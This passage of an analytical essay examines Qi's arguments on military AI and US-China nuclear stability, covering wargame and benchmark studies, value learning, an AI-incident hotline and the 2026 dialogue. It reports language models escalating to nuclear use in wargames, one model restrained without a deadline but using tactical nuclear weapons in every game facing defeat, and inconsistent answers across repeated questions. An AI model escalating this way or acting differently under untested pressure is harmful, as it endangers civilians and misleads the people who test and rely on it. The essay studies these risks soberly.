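Singer objects to how people have used the study. He writes that the models turned to nuclear weapons "95% of the time", although the figure is the share of games in which at least one side used a nuclear weapon, not the share of decisions. He mainly argues that political leaders would never hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine or blindly follow its advice. Authoritarian leaders would be even less willing, he argues, and China reserves launch authority for the chairman of its Central Military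 Commission. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He thinks the real dangers are arms races, human miscalculation and weapons that leave leaders less time to decide.

Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He is interested in how they reason because they may help with intelligence and crisis planning. Singer's objection is therefore strong against alarming headlines but weaker against Qi's argument, which requires only that leaders rely on information a machine selects, not that they obey the machine. Singer himself warns that AI errors could add to miscalculation.

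A larger test supports Qi's worry about reliability, but its models chose nuclear use less often than those in Payne's games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, with many variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in about 8 to 22 per cent. These were single multiple-choice questions with no opponent to beat, which may explain much of the difference.

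The researchers asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. Such inconsistent advice would be of little use to a president. Part of the variation came from a setting that lets models vary their answers. A military could reduce this variation, but the advice would then look more certain without being better founded.

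Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied by country, which counts against Qi's claim that AI treats decision-makers as much alike. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. In a sample of written explanations, a quarter of those for China mentioned its no-first-use pledge. The study can't show whether these differences match how the governments would behave.

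### Teaching machines human values

Qi doesn't object to making machines "smart", but he wants them to learn the basic values that people in different countries share, and to understand those values "rather than being programmed to behave as if they follow ethical principles". A machine that understood why a rule existed might act well in cases its programmers hadn't foreseen.

Developers of language models already attempt something like this by rewarding answers that human raters judge to be helpful, honest and harmless. Payne suspects that such training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline, though he can't prove it without access to the company's methods. In those games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time. When it faced defeat at a deadline, it used them in every game, though even then it tried to limit its attacks to military targets. A military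 that had tested the model only without deadlines would have badly misjudged it.

Qi's remedy would therefore require training that held up under pressures the developers had never reproduced, which is the problem of overfitting again. It would also require a way to tell real understanding from good imitation. Tests of behaviour alone can't do this, and Qi says that nobody can fully examine how most of these systems reach their decisions. The two countries would also have to agree on more than general principles. Chinese and American officers may all value civilian lives, but they would still have to decide how much risk their own soldiers should accept to protect the shepherds in Qi's example.

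Good values would not correct false information. If a system with humane values wrongly detected incoming missiles, it might recommend a terrible response in order to save lives. Value learning could reduce the risk of ethical errors, but accurate sensors, independent warnings and time to check them would do more to prevent a mistaken nuclear war.

### How the danger might change with experience

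Horowitz argues that the effect of AI on stability may change as militaries get used to it. He describes three stages:

- **Automation bias:** People expect more of a new technology than it can do. They may trust a faulty warning or take risks because they overrate their surveillance. Horowitz considers this the most dangerous stage.
- **Trust gap:** The technology improves, but people have lost confidence in it. They may then ignore a system that could have shown them a warning was false.
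- **Calibration:** Experience brings expectations into line with what the technology can do.

He gives the Union Army in the American Civil War as an example of a trust gap. Its leading generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were ready for use. But a little distrust can be useful, since it may stop operators from accepting a false missile warning.

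On this account, the dangers Qi describes may be worst in the early years and then recede. Horowitz adds that militaries have strong reasons to avoid these dangers from the start, because they want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control. But he presents the three stages as a conceptual model and says there is not yet enough evidence to settle how AI will affect nuclear stability.

It is also hard to gain experience in nuclear warning, because a missile-warning crew may never see a real attack, whereas a bank can compare millions of fraud alerts with what really happened. AI models change quickly, so officers who had learned one model's weaknesses might have to start again with its replacement. China and the United States could also be at different stages, with one side trusting its systems too much while the other assumed its own were unreliable.

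Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI when they are confident that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. A government that feared losing those forces might accept a less reliable warning system because it was faster. This connects the two halves of Qi's argument, since American AI that exposed China's missiles could push Beijing to rely on its own AI before the technology was ready.

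## The 2026 essay: competition, shared risk and proposals for managing it

Chinese and American officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to start a government dialogue on the subject. In his third text, published the following month, Qi asks how two countries racing to build military AI could still manage the dangers it creates for both.

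The essay exists in three versions, which are the English text on China-US Focus, the Chinese chapter, and the Tsinghua centre's own English edition, in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). The main difference is that both Tsinghua versions include a sentence stating that stability needs principles such as no first use of nuclear weapons, and initiatives for a mutual pledge, which the China-US Focus version lacks.

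The missing sentence contains Qi's only proposal about nuclear policy, a mutual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. If AI makes a weaker state fear for its nuclear forces, a credible pledge from the stronger state might reassure it. China already has a no-first-use policy and the United States does not, so a mutual pledge would require a bigger change from the United States. It would also still allow attacks on nuclear forces with conventional weapons, a gap Qi himself identified in 2022.

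Other differences are smaller. In Chinese, Qi says a Pentagon directive has institutionalised American restraint "to a certain extent", a qualification missing from both English versions. He also suggests in Chinese that the two countries restrict "certain" AI-enabled weapons, while the English wording covers such weapons in general.

### How the risks grow from one level to the next

Qi divides military AI into three levels. At the tactical level, which covers individual weapons and units, AI processes intelligence faster, makes drones more autonomous and shortens the time between finding a target and firing at it. He considers this one of the most intense areas of competition, but also the one where a failure would usually do limited damage.

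At the operational level, software combines information from different armed services across a theatre of war and helps commanders decide which forces should attack which targets. An error there can affect many units at once. Qi fears that a fast-moving battlefield could escape its commanders' control or "seduce" them. He doesn't explain the word, but a commander might, for instance, see a brief opportunity on a screen and order an attack he would have rejected with more time.

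The strategic level concerns nuclear deterrence. Qi repeats his earlier worries about exposed nuclear forces and misleading advice, and adds that the chance to disarm a rival could become a "temptation" for the stronger side. He also gives more attention to fabricated audio, video and news, which could mislead leaders as well as the public.

A single accident could pass through all three levels. In a hypothetical example (not Qi's), a tactical incident occurs when a faulty Chinese surveillance drone flies at an American destroyer and the crew shoots it down. Software at China's theatre headquarters might then link the shooting with several routine American flights, present them as one operation and recommend an alert. If the alert included missile units, American analysts might see launchers leaving their bases and suspect preparations for a nuclear attack. All this could happen without anyone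 giving a machine control of a weapon that matters to deterrence.

For this reason, Qi thinks keeping AI out of the launch decision isn't enough. He writes that AI's role at the strategic level goes beyond "controlling the button", because militaries have embedded it at many points in systems that combine people and machines. This extends his 2022 point that software shapes what people see before they decide. Even if each program worked as intended, together they could mislead everyone who relied on them.

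Xiao and colleagues print a proposal for dealing with this by Sun Chenghao, who also wrote a chapter for the Tsinghua report. He suggests that the two countries break nuclear weapon systems and possible conflicts into separate steps and look for the risks at each one. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic, and that some uses may be beneficial. But if either country honestly listed the steps that involve AI, it would also show its rival where to attack. The two governments could begin with an imaginary system, which would reveal less but might miss the weaknesses of the real ones.

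### Why Qi thinks the rivalry is worse than a security dilemma

In a security dilemma, two states only want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's defensive preparations for a threat. Both arm themselves and end up less secure. Qi thinks military AI creates a worse problem, because China and the United States each want to change the balance in their own favour as well as protect what they have. They could "win the race but lose security".

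A simple game shows why the motive matters. (The numbers are not Qi's.) Suppose each government ranks four outcomes from 4, the best, to 1, the worst:

| Outcome for one government | Security dilemma | Rivalry for advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It arms and its rival holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and its rival arms | 1 | 1 |

In the security dilemma, a government that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same, because it gets 4 by holding back and only 3 by arming. Reassurance can therefore stop the race. In the rivalry for advantage, arming is better whatever the rival does, so both governments arm and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Explaining their intentions wouldn't help, because each intends to get ahead. They would need an agreement that each could check and enforce, or enough future dealings that cheating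 would leave the cheater worse off.

In the Chinese version, Qi writes that the predicament is not a security dilemma and that neither side starts from satisfaction with the status quo. In the English version, he writes that it is "not simply" a security dilemma and that preserving the status quo is not the only motive. The English claim is weaker and easier to defend. If fear accounts for part of the race, reassurance could still slow it.

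Qi offers little evidence for either version. He says both countries invest heavily, regard each other as their main competitor and treat new deployments by the other side as a reason to catch up. A state that feared falling behind would do the same, so we can't tell from spending alone which motive is stronger. He is nonetheless more certain than he was in 2021, when he left open whether an AI arms race had begun. In 2026, he says an AI race has clearly become a new driver of military competition, even though Chinese officials deny seeking an arms race and senior American officers have tried to signal restraint.

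He also calls the contest for military advantage "a classic zero-sum dynamic". That description can't cover the whole relationship, because in a zero-sum game one player's loss is the other's gain, and both countries would lose from an accidental war. Their shared interest in avoiding one makes most of his proposals possible, including those that would do nothing to end the race.

### The official positions Qi cites

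Qi finds some common ground in what the two governments have said. On the American side, he cites Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. He also cites an American political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which calls for compliance with international law and safeguards against bias, accidents and unintended escalation.

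Qi cites China's *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Initiative* and its position paper on regulating military AI. China says countries should develop military AI prudently, keep it under human control and prevent an arms race. It also wants states to negotiate widely accepted rules through the United Nations.

Qi describes the Chinese approach as "somewhat more explicitly regulatory", but his examples hardly support this. The American directive sets procedures that the Pentagon must follow when it develops weapons. The Chinese documents he names set out principles for states in general, and he gives no Chinese equivalent of the American reviews. He may mean that China is more supportive of international rules. His more modest conclusion, that the two positions do not conflict "in spirit", is fairer, although it does not explain what either government means by human control.

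The closest thing to a joint commitment in the essay is a statement by Xi and President Joe Biden that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. Qi dates it to December 2024, but the two presidents met in November, as Sun says in his chapter. Qi calls the statement an important political foundation, but by his own account of embedded AI, it covers only one point in a much larger system.

### What changed in Qi's proposals

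Qi's earlier proposals included specific limits on what the two militaries could do. In 2026, he keeps the concerns behind them but asks for less:

| Proposal in 2021–22 | Nearest equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|
| No attacks on nuclear command systems | No such ban; support for human control of nuclear weapons |
| Limits on military AI in sensitive areas | No such limits; a warning that escalation is more likely in "sensitive domains and regions" |
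| No autonomous weapons against strategic forces | A general principle that AI-enabled weapons need conditions on their use |

The last of these changes is especially large. Commanders would know what a ban on sending autonomous weapons against nuclear forces prohibited, but they could learn almost nothing from a principle that countries should use AI weapons "only under certain conditions and in certain ways" until somebody named the conditions. Qi admits that the principle lacks complete benchmarks. He still thinks the two countries should support it through the United Nations or among the five permanent members of the Security Council, because political resistance is strong and any start would be useful.

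He doesn't explain why he has become more modest, but there is a good reason to be. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, points out that military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI and hard to observe in weapons. A satellite photograph can't show whether a drone chooses its own targets, and a software update could add or remove that ability overnight. Much of the underlying technology also has civilian uses. A program that recognises lorries may serve a logistics company or help an army find missile launchers.

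Kahl's objection counts more against limits on what a weapon may contain than against rules about visible behaviour. If the two navies agreed to keep unmanned craft a certain distance from each other's submarines, each could try to detect violations without knowing what software the craft used. A ban on attacking nuclear command systems falls between these cases because a missile strike on a command centre would be obvious, but a government might not notice an intrusion into its network or know who was responsible.

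Qi also suggests that China and the United States might one day share some information about how they test and validate their systems. This could help each side understand the other's safety procedures without either handing over its software. But neither could easily tell whether the system on the other's deployed weapons was the one that had passed the tests.

Sun thinks low trust and the difficulty of verification make it better to build on principles the two governments have already accepted than to rush into substantive military talks. He suggests asking Britain, France and Russia to endorse human control of nuclear weapons, then extending the principle to other powerful strategic weapons. Qi goes further, proposing regular communication on military AI. He says the subject could become as central to bilateral security talks as nuclear weapons.

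Both men see a role for Track II dialogue. Qi wants governments to let scholars do joint research and to use the results in military decisions. He says such talks have already had "tangible policy impact", though he names no policy as an example. In the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, each side has published three reports on AI terminology, a more limited but useful result. If one military tells the other during an emergency that a system is "unreliable", both need to understand that word in the same way.

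### A channel for AI accidents

Qi's most developed proposal is a communication channel for accidents involving AI. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, explains in her own chapter that such a channel is needed because, as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, governments may mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack.

Qi models the channel partly on the hotline between Washington and Moscow. In the Chinese edition of Xiao and colleagues, Dong Ting, another researcher at the centre, describes how the hotline began. During the Cuban missile crisis, one important letter from Nikita Khrushchev to John F. Kennedy took almost twelve hours to decode. The two countries agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, and leaders first used it in a crisis during the 1967 war in the Middle East. Dong says that the hotline settled none of the basic conflicts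 of the Cold War, but that it gave leaders time, so they didn't have to react at once.

Qi gives his channel a similarly narrow job. Officials would use it to establish whether a dangerous anomaly was real, confined to one place, the result of a system working poorly, the product of deliberately false signals, or still spreading. They would leave the question of blame for later. A prepared template would tell them what to send:

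- the period in which the incident happened
- the affected sector
- how confident they were, at that stage, about who or what had caused it
- any signs of spoofing, meaning deliberately false signals
- what they had done to stop the problem spreading.

Suppose six Chinese surveillance drones leave their patrol routes at 2.10 a.m. and fly toward an American destroyer. Chinese officers report over the channel that the problem began at that time and affects one type of drone in one patrol area. They don't yet know the cause, but the drones' satellite navigation doesn't match their motion sensors, which suggests that somebody may have sent them false signals. The officers have ordered every other drone of that type to land.

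American officers can compare this with what they see. Radar from several ships confirms that the six drones are real, not an error in one ship's software. Other drones are turning back, as the Chinese officers said they would, and no other Chinese forces are moving toward the fleet. The destroyer's captain may still shoot down a drone that comes too close, but his superiors have less reason to treat the episode as the start of an attack. The two sides can find out later who sent the false signals.

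The example works because the Americans can check much of the message. An attacker would also want its victim to believe the attack was an accident. Suppose American officers initially put the chance of an accident at 50 per cent. If China would always report a real accident, and would send the same message in 40 per cent of deliberate attacks, the report raises that chance to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 71 per cent. If China would also send it in every deliberate attack, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

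Actions that an attacker would not want to copy are more convincing. Suppose that only 5 per cent of attackers would both report an accident and visibly ground the rest of their drones, because grounding them would weaken the attack. The same calculation then gives about a 95 per cent chance that the report is true. A good template should therefore favour information that the other side can observe, such as which units have stopped operating. A claim about the cause of a fault is much harder to check, which is another reason to leave blame for later.

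Governments also have an incentive to say nothing, especially when a fault is more serious than an embarrassing drone malfunction. If China told the United States that part of its missile-warning network had failed, it might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would also be disclosing a military weakness and might reveal the best moment to attack. Governments could therefore stop using the channel in the emergencies where a false alarm would be most dangerous. Officials might partly avoid this problem by describing the affected sector in broad terms, though a vague report would also be less reassuring.

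Qi's earlier reasoning about repeated games suggests another limit. A government that lied about an accident would find it hard to use the channel again, so in peacetime it has reason to be honest. It has less reason to be if its leaders think war is imminent and no longer care about the next incident. The channel also needs time to work. It could help with a drone that has strayed for an hour, but a long-range missile arrives in about half an hour, and officials might spend much of that time finding out whether their own system had failed. The channel is therefore more likely to stop a small accident from becoming a crisis than to help leaders who already believe an attack is under way.

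### What the government dialogue had done by December 2026

The dialogue that Xi and Trump agreed on in May began in September. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the first session was part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported beforehand that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was willing to discuss "shared risks", although the Trump administration had rejected the AI industry's calls to slow development. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that the American side then proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

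Both governments accepted the idea at a summit in Washington later that month. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries would create a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. The channel resembles Qi's proposal of three months earlier, but there is no evidence that his essay influenced it, and Xiao and others had called for something similar.

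The governments had agreed on the channel's purpose before its details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Qi's template is meant to answer those questions. The new name adds another complication, because the White House said the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", a term that usually means systems far more capable than people. An officer might reasonably wonder whether to use a "super intelligence" channel to report that a simple program had misread a radar signal, although that could be the more dangerous failure.

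In November, Bessent still said the dialogue would create the channel. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected the two countries to share testing methods. Qi had suggested sharing them only as a future possibility, and for military systems in particular. Sharing tests of commercial models would be easier but would reveal little about the software in a missile-warning centre.

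Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By his account, the promise extends beyond the nuclear weapons covered by the 2024 statement. But he didn't define "major" in the reported remarks, and Kahl's objection applies here too, because an outside observer can't see whether a person or a program approved an attack.

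The people running the dialogue may also be the wrong ones to handle a military emergency. Bessent leads the American side and trade officials arranged the first session, but military officers would be the first to know if a drone or warning system failed. Qi anticipated this problem when he wrote that managing military AI requires coordination among many departments. The separate work on military crisis communications could fill the gap if it lets officers exchange the information in Qi's template. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
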